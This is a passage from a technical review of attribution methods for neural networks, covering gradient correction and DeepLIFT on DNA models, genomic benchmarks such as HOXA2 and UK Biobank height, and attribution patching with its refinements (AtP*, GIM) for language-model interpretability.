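G′(l, a) = G(l, a) − ¼ [G(l, A) + G(l, C) + G(l, G) + G(l, T)]

Here G(l, a) is the gradient for base a at position l. For example, take one position inside a motif, which holds a G, and one in the background, which holds an A:

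| Position | A | C | G | T | Score of the base present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, gradient | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Motif, corrected | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Background, gradient | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Background, corrected | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The mean is 1.2 in both cases. Before the correction, the background base scores about two thirds as much as the motif base, although the gradient predicts that replacing it would change the output by at most 0.2. After the correction, it scores an eighth as much as the motif base. The correction doesn't change the differences between bases, so the predicted effect of changing G to A in the motif is −0.9 either way.

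The correction can't fix saturation. If the output is flat and all four gradients are zero, their mean is zero too, so the corrected scores are still zero.

### The correction as a reference

Subtracting the mean gradient is equivalent to changing the reference. With a reference of ¼ for every base, gradient×input summed over the four entries equals the gradient for the base present minus the mean of the four gradients, which is the corrected score.

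Any other reference whose entries add up to 1 also cancels a constant added to all four gradients. The background frequencies in the GATA1 and TAL1 test add up to 1, so the perpendicular component can't explain why gradient×input and integrated gradients missed motifs there.

Shrikumar and colleagues had come close to this correction in 2016, when they adjusted the first layer's filters so that the four weights at each position average zero. The gradient for an input base is a weighted sum of those filter weights, so the four gradients at each position in the sequence also average zero. For a plain gradient on real DNA, the two procedures give the same scores, except possibly near the ends of a sequence if the network pads it with zeros.

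They did it for a different reason, to stop some positions in a filter from getting scores that were systematically too high or too low. The results can also differ for integrated gradients with an all-zeros reference. After the 2016 adjustment, a first-layer filter responds to an all-zeros input as it would to an equal mixture of the four bases, so the whole path changes. Subtracting the mean from finished scores doesn't change the path.

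### How large the noise is

Majdandzic's team measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position. At 0° the gradient has no component perpendicular to the simplex, and at 90° it is entirely perpendicular. In a typical map, 5–15% of positions had an angle above 60°, 10–20% above 45°, and 20–40% above 30°.

By these percentages, the gradient at a typical position is hardly better aligned with the simplex than chance, although the team concludes that the networks largely align with it. In four dimensions, random gradient directions would exceed those angles about 6%, 18% and 39% of the time. Alignment is somewhat better at motif positions, where *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), a workshop version of the work, reports a standard deviation of about 25°, compared with about 33° for random directions. The spread was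 wider in the background, which makes stray scores more likely there.

The 2023 test used 20,000 simulated sequences, each 200 bases long. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs drawn from a pool for five proteins. The pool for the negative sequences also included 100 other motifs. The team trained two convolutional networks, each with either a ReLU or an exponential activation in the first layer, and repeated the training 50 times from different random initial weights.

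They corrected plain saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over several references. The correction consistently improved measures of how well all four methods' maps matched the planted motifs. The 2023 paper calls the improvement substantial, while the 2021 version, which tested saliency maps and integrated gradients, calls it "quite modest, though very consistent".

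The geometry supports the more modest description. The cosine similarity between a gradient and the correct map equals the similarity after correction multiplied by the cosine of the angle. Correction can therefore raise the similarity at a position by at most 1 minus that cosine, which is 0.09 at 25° and 0.5 at 60°, so a few positions can improve a lot while most hardly change.

The correction does not fix every problem with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to every entry, and the team ran integrated gradients from an all-zeros reference, so both methods take gradients at inputs off the simplex. Subtracting the mean removes the part of those gradients perpendicular to the simplex, but the rest still depends on how the network behaves on inputs that cannot represent DNA.

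The improvement for expected gradients may not carry over to other software. The team used shuffled references, but describes multiplying the averaged gradients by the input to get one score per position. The definition of integrated gradients requires multiplying by the difference from the reference and summing over the four entries. This would have cancelled the perpendicular component without any correction.

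The correct map is unknown for networks trained on measured protein binding, so the team used the average map from 50 networks as a substitute. After correction, positions with large angles moved closer to that average. This is good evidence that the perpendicular component varies randomly between networks, because averaging over 50 of them would cancel it. It is weaker evidence that the corrected map is right, because removing something the average lacks will bring a map closer to the average.

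Larger random starting weights led to larger perpendicular components, as expected if training does little to remove them. Mutagenesis needs no correction, because it only runs the network on possible sequences. Noise from shattered gradients, which change unpredictably between nearby inputs, can also point along the simplex, where the correction does not remove it.

### Checking what the network learned

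A motif can also score poorly because the network never learned it well. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, Koo and Ploenzke (2019) point out that a noisy map alone doesn't reveal whether the attribution method or the network is at fault. They recommend global importance analysis, which inserts a motif into many random sequences and measures how much the average output changes. Randomising the rest of the sequence averages out chance matches and other motifs that might hide the effect.

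The same procedure can detect saturation if the researcher inserts one copy, then two, then three. Koo and Ploenzke report that the effects of multiple copies added up in a network that predicted binding by the protein RBFOX1, so the output had not flattened over the range tested.

Labelson et al. (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, found that networks that were more accurate on new sequences didn't necessarily give better saliency maps. Conventional regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting noise in its training data, could achieve both when carefully tuned. Part of what looks like a fault in the gradient may therefore come from the network's training.

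*seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022) addresses this problem with software that generates sequences from a rule, trains networks on them, and tests whether the networks' decisions follow the rule. Users can vary the amount of training data, the noise and the complexity of the rule. This helps them choose a network design before comparing attribution methods on it, so that they don't blame a sound method for the faults of a weak network.

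More recent simulations have mostly used attribution as a tool instead of testing it. *inMOTIFin* (2025) presents software for inserting motifs into sequences and returns to the GATA and TAL task with 1,000 backgrounds made by shuffling real DNA. Its DeepLIFT plots highlight the bases of the appropriate motifs for each of the three outputs. This agrees with the 2017 results, but successful examples alone can't show how often the method fails.

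*BaGGLS* (2025) introduces a statistical method for finding interactions between motifs and tests it on integrated-gradients scores from five shallow networks. The task is to recognise a two-part motif for the protein REST, with the parts in a fixed order and at a fixed spacing. The scores were noisy, but adding them up within each motif and fitting a regression to many sequences recovered the interaction between the two parts. Pooling works here because random errors average out over the 2,000 sequences in each evaluation set. It would not correct a systematic error, such as the failure of integrated gradients to credit the larger input of a minimum.

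These studies are hard to combine. According to *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?*, a 2025 preprint, new models keep appearing, each with its own architecture, evaluations and ways of testing explanations.

### How much of the failure is saturation

None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to the errors of gradient×input, but some of their comparisons rule causes in or out. In the most informative comparison, at the first convolutional layer in the Prakash benchmark, DeepLIFT consistently beat the gradient multiplied by the activation. The one-hot constraint applies to the input, so the perpendicular component doesn't enter either score at that layer. Errors in the slope, from saturation or thresholds, are therefore a likely cause of the gap, although DeepLIFT also had the benefit of shuffled references.

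The gap between DeepLIFT and gradient×input is harder to interpret at the input. Gradient×input used the raw gradient for the base present, which includes the perpendicular component, while DeepLIFT's shuffled references cancel that component. Correcting the gradient first would have shown how much of DeepLIFT's lead came from handling saturation.

Saturation doesn't appear to cause most of the errors. If it did, integrated gradients should have beaten gradient×input in every dataset, even with some errors from its path. In some datasets, the path added errors that did at least as much harm as the flat gradients it removed. Noise and the choice of reference therefore deserve as much attention in DNA models as saturation. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, a 2026 review, also lists flat gradients as one of several difficulties, along with the choice of reference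 and scores that change with retraining.

A better experiment would first replace each planted motif with random bases and keep only the motifs whose removal lowers the output. It would then score those motifs with the raw gradient, the corrected gradient and DeepLIFT, using the same shuffled references for every method that needs them. If the corrected gradient recovers a motif that the raw gradient missed, noise was hiding it. Motifs that only DeepLIFT recovers would be the best candidates for saturation. The filter would discard redundant motifs, so those would need a separate test that removes all the copies together.

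## Models trained on measured genomes

Researchers have no list of correct motifs for networks trained on measurements from living cells. Laboratories can measure where a protein binds or how active a stretch of DNA is, but not which bases a network used to make its prediction. Researchers instead compare attribution scores with known binding sites or the measured effects of mutations. They also check whether different methods agree and whether the scores stay the same when they retrain the network.

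Even perfect attribution scores can highlight the wrong bases if the network has learned something other than biology. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) found this in a network that predicts how accessible DNA is at each base. One way to measure accessibility is with Tn5, an enzyme that inserts tags into open DNA, but does so more readily at some sequences than at others. Scores for the shape of the signal highlighted those sequences as well as motifs. The scores were probably correct, because the network had learned the enzyme's bias. The team therefore trained a small network on inaccessible background regions until it had learned the bias, froze it, and trained the main network to account for the rest of the signal. After this change, the main network's scores no longer highlighted the Tn5 sequences.

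Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because two methods can make the same error. For example, Rescale and integrated gradients give identical attributions for the minimum of 2 and 1, and both assign zero to the 2. In *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* (2025), in silico mutagenesis and GradCAM mostly found the same motifs, although GradCAM had done badly on the harder simulated DNA.

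Stability is easy to achieve without being right, since a method that returned the same map for every network would be perfectly stable.

### Finding HOXA2 sites

A study of mouse embryos had a nearly independent way to check attribution scores. Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning*, trained networks on the binding of MEIS, a family of proteins, in three tissues. Another protein, HOXA2, helps MEIS bind to DNA and is produced in only two of the tissues. A network that predicts where MEIS binds less in the third tissue should therefore rely on HOXA2 motifs. The team kept the HOXA2 binding data out of training and used them only to check the scores.

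For each region, the researchers took the highest-scoring spot and counted it as correct only if two replicate experiments both showed HOXA2 binding in a 500-base window around it. Mutagenesis matched or outperformed integrated gradients, especially in deeper networks. Gradient×input generally did worse than both, except in one shallow network. The researchers concluded that the slope at a single point poorly predicts the response to a mutation in deep, nonlinear networks. Either saturation or shattered gradients would have this effect.

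The accuracy of the scores' total mattered little for finding HOXA2 sites. Integrated gradients needed as many as 512 steps for its scores to add up reliably to within 5% of the change in output, but it found the sites nearly as well with 16.

Phuycharoen and colleagues also retrained each network ten times and compared the top spots in 1,000 regions. A stability of 1 means that all ten networks gave the same spots, and 0 means that the spots agreed no better than chance. Some of their results were:

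| Network | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | Mutagenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 200-base input | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| One layer, 600-base input | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Deep, trained only on the tissue differences | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Deep, trained first on all the MEIS data | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The choice of network affected stability much more than the choice of attribution method. An unstable map may therefore be a sign of too little training data, which changing the method won't fix.

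The HOXA2 test provides little evidence about redundancy because it checks only one spot per region. A method could miss every second copy of a motif without doing worse on the test. The paper mentions a related problem in networks that use only max pooling to combine positions. If two copies of a motif produce signals of 5 and 4, the pooled value is 5. Destroying the weaker copy leaves that value unchanged, and destroying the stronger one lowers it only to 4. Adding average pooling, which responds to both copies, seemed to reduce the problem.

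### Mutating one motif and rescoring the others

An ordinary attribution map can't show whether one motif depends on another. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, introduced Deep Feature Interaction Maps to find such dependence. (Greenside and another of the paper's authors, Anshul Kundaje, had also worked on DeepLIFT.) The procedure has four steps:

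1. Compute DeepLIFT scores for the original sequence.
2. Mutate one base or motif, called the source.
3. Compute the scores again.
4. For every other base or motif, called a target, subtract its new score from its old one.

The result is the Feature Interaction Score:

FIS(target | source) = C(target, original sequence) − C(target, mutated sequence)

Here C is the DeepLIFT score, added up over all the bases if the target is a motif.

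Two small networks show what the sign means. The two-switch network needs only one of its inputs, while ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 1) needs both. With both inputs at 1, a reference of (0, 0) and the Rescale rule, setting i₁ to 0 has these effects on the score of i₂:

| Network | Score before | Score after | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both inputs are needed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

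The original scores are identical, but the interaction scores have opposite signs. A negative score means credit shifted from the source to the target, and a positive one means the target's contribution depended on the source. Greenside and colleagues use absolute values in some analyses, which removes this distinction. Gradient×input would miss the redundancy here, because i₂ scores 0 both before and after if a ReLU's slope at 0 is taken to be 0.

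The method can detect redundancy among three copies when one is enough. Mutating the copies in pairs would miss this redundancy. Each copy starts with a score of ⅓, which rises to ½ after one of the others is mutated, so the interaction score is −⅙.

Testing single mutations also takes far fewer runs than testing pairs. A sequence of 1,000 bases has 3,000 possible single-base mutations, so testing them all takes 3,001 runs, including one for the original sequence. Testing every pair would take about 4.5 million.

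### GATA1 and TAL1 in living cells

For a test on measured data, Greenside and colleagues trained a network on GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1 binding in K562, a human leukaemia cell line. The network took 1,000-base sequences as input and was trained to distinguish sites bound by these proteins from other accessible DNA. Its average auROC was 0.953.

The team then mutated GATA1 motifs and recorded how the scores of TAL1 motifs changed, using about 272,000 pairs of motifs. In their example sequence, the TAL1 motif's score drops when the GATA1 motif is mutated, so the network has learned a cooperative effect between the two. Interactions were significantly stronger for pairs within 20 bases of each other than for those 20–50, 50–100 or 100–200 bases apart, though some pairs about 70 bases apart still interacted strongly. Mutating TAL1 and rescoring GATA1 gave a similar distribution.

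Laboratory evidence supports both findings. Experiments had already shown that the two proteins bind together, and a separate study of natural variation found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 bases away. The size of individual scores is less certain because the team mutated whole motifs by replacing their bases with background frequencies, and part of the change could come from the network's response to this unfamiliar input.

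They also tested the method on natural variants that change how strongly a protein binds. Earlier experiments had identified such variants for five proteins, along with control variants that had no measurable effect. Using a network trained on accessibility, the team recorded each variant's strongest interaction with any base up to 15 positions away. For all five proteins, the variants that affect binding had significantly stronger interactions than the controls. One SPI1 variant lies outside the GGAA core of the protein's motif, but changing it from T to C removed the core's score entirely.

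Plain gradients gave the same overall result as DeepLIFT in this test. But telling strong effects from no effect is fairly easy, so the test doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate. Greenside and colleagues recommend running more than one attribution method, because any error in the scores carries over to the interactions.

### Plain saliency in a study of height

*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) ranks plain saliency above both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Reynolds and Pan trained networks to predict height using the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health data. Each person was represented by more than half a million numbers rather than a DNA sequence. Each number was 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies the person had of the less common version at one position where people commonly differ. About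 300,000 people remained after quality control. The networks had three hidden layers of ReLUs and a linear output.

The benchmark measured three things:

- **Recall.** Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many ranked in the top 1%. A quarter were additive, meaning each copy has the same effect. The others were dominant (one copy is enough), recessive (two copies are needed) or epistatic (the effect depends on a second variant).
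- **Precision.** They gave a network a decoy for each real variant by shuffling genotypes between people, which removes any link to height. Precision is 1 minus the number of decoys in the top 1% divided by the number of real variants there.
- **Variability.** They trained ten networks and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean.

They ran each method with and without SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input. The composite score combines recall, precision and a stability score derived from variability:

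| Method | Recall | Precision | Variability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.585 | 0.916 | 0.383 | 0.661 |
| Saliency, smoothed | 0.588 | 0.917 | 0.413 | 0.651 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.400 | 0.768 | 0.456 | 0.528 |
| DeepLIFT, smoothed | 0.610 | 0.851 | 0.426 | 0.639 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.400 | 0.768 | 0.457 | 0.527 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.610 | 0.849 | 0.430 | 0.637 |

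A fourth method, Gradient SHAP, scored almost the same as integrated gradients. Saliency's top 11,703 inputs included about 900 decoys, and DeepLIFT's included about 2,200.

Most of the gap in recall came from dominant variants. Saliency found 99% of them and DeepLIFT only 39%, while a standard linear test of each variant found 83%. For recessive variants, saliency found 15% and DeepLIFT 1%, which is no better than chance. Each method found all the additive variants and 20% of the epistatic ones.

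These results probably have little to do with saturation. The reference was the most common genotype at each position, and only 10–14% of people carried each artificial dominant variant, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scored it zero in the other 86–90%. Saliency, by the paper's formula, is the slope alone, so people without the variant can also contribute to its average. Reynolds and Pan averaged the absolute scores over people, which lowered the ranks of rarer variants under DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. If 12% of people carry one variant and the less common version of another makes up 30% of all copies, the second gets almost five times the average score from these two methods for the same slope.

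This would also explain why smoothing helped DeepLIFT and integrated gradients but not saliency. Noise moves everyone's input away from the reference, and it doesn't average out completely over a limited number of noisy copies. Some of the slope then contributes to the attribution even in people with the most common genotype.

The benchmark left out gradient×input with the same reference, which would have tested this explanation because it combines saliency's slope with DeepLIFT's weighting. The near-identical results for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also suggest that these networks were close to linear. Saliency's higher ranking is therefore good evidence for using it to find variants that a height model is sensitive to, especially rare ones, but it doesn't show that gradients handle saturation in networks that take DNA sequences as input. Someone who wants to know how much each variant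 contributes to differences between people may prefer DeepLIFT's weighting, even if it lowered DeepLIFT's ranking here, since a rare variant affects few people.

### What current models use

Researchers tend to use DeepLIFT for models that predict binding or accessibility from a short stretch of DNA. ChromBPNet takes 2,114 bases as input and builds on BPNet, an earlier network that predicts the binding of single proteins. Pampari and colleagues applied DeepLIFT to both, then used a program called TF-MODISco to group the high-scoring stretches into motifs. The grouping step requires scores for tens of thousands of sequences, which favours a fast attribution method.

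In a line of liver cancer cells, the two networks' scores for CTCF motifs had a correlation above 0.89, even though ChromBPNet had learned from accessibility and BPNet from measured CTCF binding. BPNet's scores had a correlation of only −0.1 with the amount of accessibility around the motif. These results are strong evidence that both networks had learned how much each site matters for CTCF, but weaker evidence that DeepLIFT is accurate, because it produced both sets of scores and could have made the same errors in each.

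Later studies also use DeepLIFT. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) averages DeepLIFT scores over ChromBPNet models trained on different parts of the data, which should reduce differences due to training. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* adds up the predicted binding signals in the region of interest and applies DeepLIFT to the total, because the model predicts a grid of signals and DeepLIFT explains a single number.

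Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome uses mutagenesis instead. It takes about a million bases as input and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement for human DNA, including gene expression and splicing (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). Mutagenesis suits this model because a single run shows a mutation's effect on all 5,930 outputs, whereas DeepLIFT needs a separate backward pass for each. Mutagenesis also needs no special rules for attention layers.

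AlphaGenome's final version learned to reproduce the predictions of earlier versions on randomly mutated sequences, and leaving out the mutations made it worse at predicting the effects of variants. This kind of training makes mutagenesis results more trustworthy, because mutagenesis depends on good predictions for sequences that don't occur in the reference genome.

Computing time limits in-silico mutagenesis to short stretches of DNA. AlphaGenome takes up to a second per variant on one high-end graphics processor, so testing every single-base substitution in a 100-base stretch takes at most five minutes, but doing the same for its entire input could take five weeks.

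Some studies use both methods. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* applies mutagenesis to Enformer, another large model, and DeepLIFT to a model of accessibility. Plain saliency is also still in use. *Predictive modeling of gene expression and localization of DNA binding site* (2026) uses it to locate binding sites in promoters.

### Comparing scores with laboratory mutations

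Researchers usually predict a variant's effect by running the model on the sequence with and without the variant and comparing the two predictions, instead of using attribution. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) and *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* (2026) both take the difference between the predictions in this way.

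Avsec and colleagues tested such predictions against CAGI5, a set of experiments that mutated regulatory DNA one base at a time and measured the activity of an attached gene. AlphaGenome's predictions of accessibility in the matching cell type had an average correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, about the same as ChromBPNet's. A regression that combined several kinds of prediction across all cell types raised this to 0.65.

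These numbers compare models, but they also limit how well laboratory data can test attribution methods. The difference between two predictions contains no attribution error, so any disagreement with the experiment comes from the model or the measurements. A correlation of 0.57 means that the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in measured effects, so an attribution method could describe the model perfectly and still match the laboratory data poorly.

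None of these teams ran gradients, DeepLIFT and mutagenesis on the same network and compared all three with measured mutations. Phuycharoen's team left out DeepLIFT and compared against binding sites instead of mutations, and Greenside's team left mutagenesis out of their test on variants. A three-way comparison would be useful, but data from single mutations would favour mutagenesis because it computes the network's prediction for that same experiment.

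### Two copies of a motif

If either of two copies of a motif is enough to activate a gene, in silico mutagenesis of one copy at a time gives each a score of zero. These scores correctly predict the result of a laboratory experiment, in which destroying one copy would also have no effect. But they don't show that the gene is active because of the motif.

In *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*, Movva, Greenside and colleagues (2019) looked for the motifs behind measured gene activity. They chose DeepLIFT over mutagenesis partly because regulatory DNA often has redundant motifs, which mutagenesis can miss. They also wanted to avoid the computation mutagenesis requires, which is 435 model runs for each of their 145-base sequences.

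DeepLIFT's positive score could, however, mislead a geneticist who wants to know whether a patient's mutation is harmful, if a second copy of the motif makes the mutation harmless. The 2024 review *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction* calls mutagenesis one of the most crucial approaches for models of variant effects. Mutagenesis also needs no reference input and avoids the noise that one-hot coding adds to gradients. But Phuycharoen and colleagues warn that it is prone to adversarial effects, in which a small change to the input causes a wrong prediction, and that the network needs enough training data to handle mutations it has never seen.

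Larger mutations solve part of the problem. *TSPTFBS 2.0* (2023), a tool for plant DNA, blanks out ten bases at a time to imitate deletions made by gene editing. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* (2026) removes whole motifs. Both methods can detect a motif too strong for a single-base change to disable, but not one with a redundant copy elsewhere.

The motif study also compared its predictions with experiments that knocked out the gene for CEBPB, a protein that binds DNA. Some predictions agreed with the experiments in direction, and others didn't. The disagreements are hard to interpret because removing a motif affects one site, while removing the protein affects every site it binds and changes the cell in other ways.

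Repeating mutagenesis after changing a sequence can reveal whether the effect of one part depends on another, much as Deep Feature Interaction Maps do. Avsec and colleagues examined a small insertion that activates the gene TAL1 in leukaemia. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 bases of the site affected the model's prediction for TAL1, but with the insertion present, mutations in two motifs did. The insertion had created one of them, a binding site for the protein MYB. The other, a nearby motif whose role is still unknown, affected the prediction only when the insertion was present.

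The choice of method therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| What will this variant do? | The difference between predictions for the two versions |
| Which single-base changes would matter? | In silico mutagenesis |
| Does the output need this motif? | Removing the whole motif |
| Which motifs contribute, including redundant ones? | DeepLIFT with shuffled references |
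| Does one motif depend on another? | Deep Feature Interaction Maps, or mutagenesis repeated after a change |
| Which parts of a very long sequence should be tested first? | Gradients |

Gradients are useful for very long sequences because one backward pass covers the whole input. Avsec and colleagues used them to link genes to enhancers, stretches of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from far away. They tested the links against experiments that silenced enhancers and measured the effect on genes. Adding AlphaGenome's gradient score to an existing predictor gave the best results at every distance they tested. An enhancer with a low score may still affect the gene, because saturation or redundancy can hide its effect from the gradient.

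## Language models, where scores can be checked by intervention

Researchers who study language models mostly want to know which internal parts produced an output. They can test an answer by replacing a part's activation with its value on another text and rerunning the model. This measures the effect of the replacement exactly, so they can check the gradient estimate for any single part against it. Unlike a blackened pixel or a fraction of a DNA base, the replacement is a value the model produced, although the mixture of two texts may still differ from what later layers normally receive.

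### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Attention moves information between the words of a text. At each position, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vector of each position it can read, and each comparison gives an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of those positions' value vectors.

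In a common test, a model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". In a second prompt, Anna hands over the keys, so the answer is "Tom". The quantity to explain is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom".

Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt, x, but replaces the activation of one component n with its value on the second prompt, x′. The effect is the resulting change in the quantity L:

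I(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Each component needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

The derivative comes from the run on x. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient×input with the second prompt as the reference, so it has the same weaknesses.

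An early comparison found weak agreement between attribution patching's estimates and the effects measured by intervention. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by a factor of two.

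The slope is weak evidence for that. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and two sets of scores with equal spread and that correlation would give a slope of about 0.52 from scatter alone. The outlying edges are better evidence. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one such edge from one prompt's value to the other's, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The gradient at the start therefore predicted too large a change, whereas a gradient misses a feature when the flat stretch is at the start of the path.

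Even so, on two of three tasks, the estimates recovered circuits (the sets of components and edges responsible for a behaviour) that people had found by hand at least as well as a slower search based on activation patching. Estimates can rank edges usefully even when they are inaccurate about the size of each edge's effect.

The choice of L can also make every estimate zero. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones, is zero in the original run and can't be negative. It is therefore at its minimum there, so every gradient is zero even though large changes would raise the divergence. This happens without any unit saturating, and using a logit difference instead avoids the problem.

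### Saturated attention

Ordinary saturation affects queries and keys most, because they act on the output through the softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions whose values are 1 and 0. If the first position's score is higher by 5, its weight is 0.993. Patching the key lowers that score by 10, so the weight falls to 0.007 and the output drops by 0.987. The slope at the original score is 0.0066, and multiplying it by 10 gives an estimated drop of 0.066.

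Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They ranked attention components by true effect and by estimated effect, and many of the largest discrepancies between the two rankings were for queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when patched.

Their revised method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient for that weight. In the example, this gives the full drop of 0.987. The method resembles DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in using a large step instead of the slope at the nonlinear operation, while still using the gradient for everything after it. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less than two forward passes of computation.

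A second failure can occur even without a flat region, when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate for that path is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

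AtP\* handles this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 32-layer model where the indirect effect passes through a single layer, the example's score rises from 0.01 to about 0.04. That is still too low, but it moves the component up the list of candidates for exact patching. The method requires one extra backward pass per layer.

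Exact patching of the top candidates removes false positives, but it misses components that the estimate ranked too low to test. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which lets them put a statistical limit on the effects they may have missed.

### Two positions with the same information

Recomputing the softmax doesn't help when attention is split between two positions that carry the same information. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and its cause is visible in the gradient.

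Let a_j be the attention score of position j, s_j its weight after the softmax, and g_j the derivative of the model's output z with respect to that weight. Raising a_j raises s_j at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at the rate s_j·s_k. By the chain rule,

∂z/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)·g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j·s_k·g_k

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − s_j is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

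∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_{k≠j} s_k·(g_j − g_k)

For a position that receives much of the attention, this gradient can be small for two reasons. If s_j is close to 1, all the other weights are close to 0, which is the saturation that AtP\* corrects. If the other positions have weight but contribute the same as j, the differences g_j − g_k are zero. This second case is redundancy without saturation, because no weight is near its limit.

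A head with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0] has output z = 1, and the derivatives g are also [1, 1, 0]. The formula gives 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0 for the first score, and also 0 for the second. Removing the first position's score moves all its weight to the second, so the output stays at 1, just as the prisoner still dies if only one of the two soldiers shoots. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

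AtP\* also gives zero here, which is the correct effect of patching one score. Its recomputed weights are [0, 1, 0], a change of [−0.5, 0.5, 0], and multiplying by the derivatives and summing gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

Edin and colleagues propose a repair that relies on softmax weights never being exactly zero in practice. During the backward pass only, they recompute the softmax after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights, so positions with little attention count for more in the gradient formula. For example, weights of [0.495, 0.495, 0.01] become about [0.467, 0.467, 0.066]. The gradient for the first score, which comes from its difference with the third position, rises from 0.005 to 0.031.

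Suppose the second prompt lowers a score by 8. The drop in output is then:

| | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| True drop | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

(The exact derivative also divides the gradient by the temperature, which would halve the last row.) The change improves the estimate for both scores together but makes the estimate for one score much worse, so the method will look faulty to someone who judges it by single patches.

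To measure how often this happens, Edin and colleagues examined the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case as self-repair when all the positions with more than 1% of the attention had nearly equal derivatives. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the selected cases, lowering the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone. Self-repair is therefore common, but these counts don't measure what share of a model's attention it affects.

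### Two more changes to the backward pass

The temperature change is one of three parts of a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). The other two deal with layer normalisation and products.

Layer normalisation divides activations by their spread. Removing one component shrinks that spread, so the layer amplifies the remaining components and partly compensates for the removal. GIM treats the spread as a constant during the backward pass, which leaves this compensation out of the scores.

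Gradients double count an activation's effect on a product when both factors depend on that activation. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an activation of 3 gives a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, so the attention score is 180. Setting the activation to 0 would lower the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key. GIM divides the gradient by 2 to correct for this.

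Halving is exact in this example only because the reference is zero. If the second prompt lowers the activation from 3 to 1, the score falls from 180 to 20, a drop of 160. The gradient estimate is 240, and half of that is 120. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is also a simplification because a component may feed the query much more than the key, or the reverse.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

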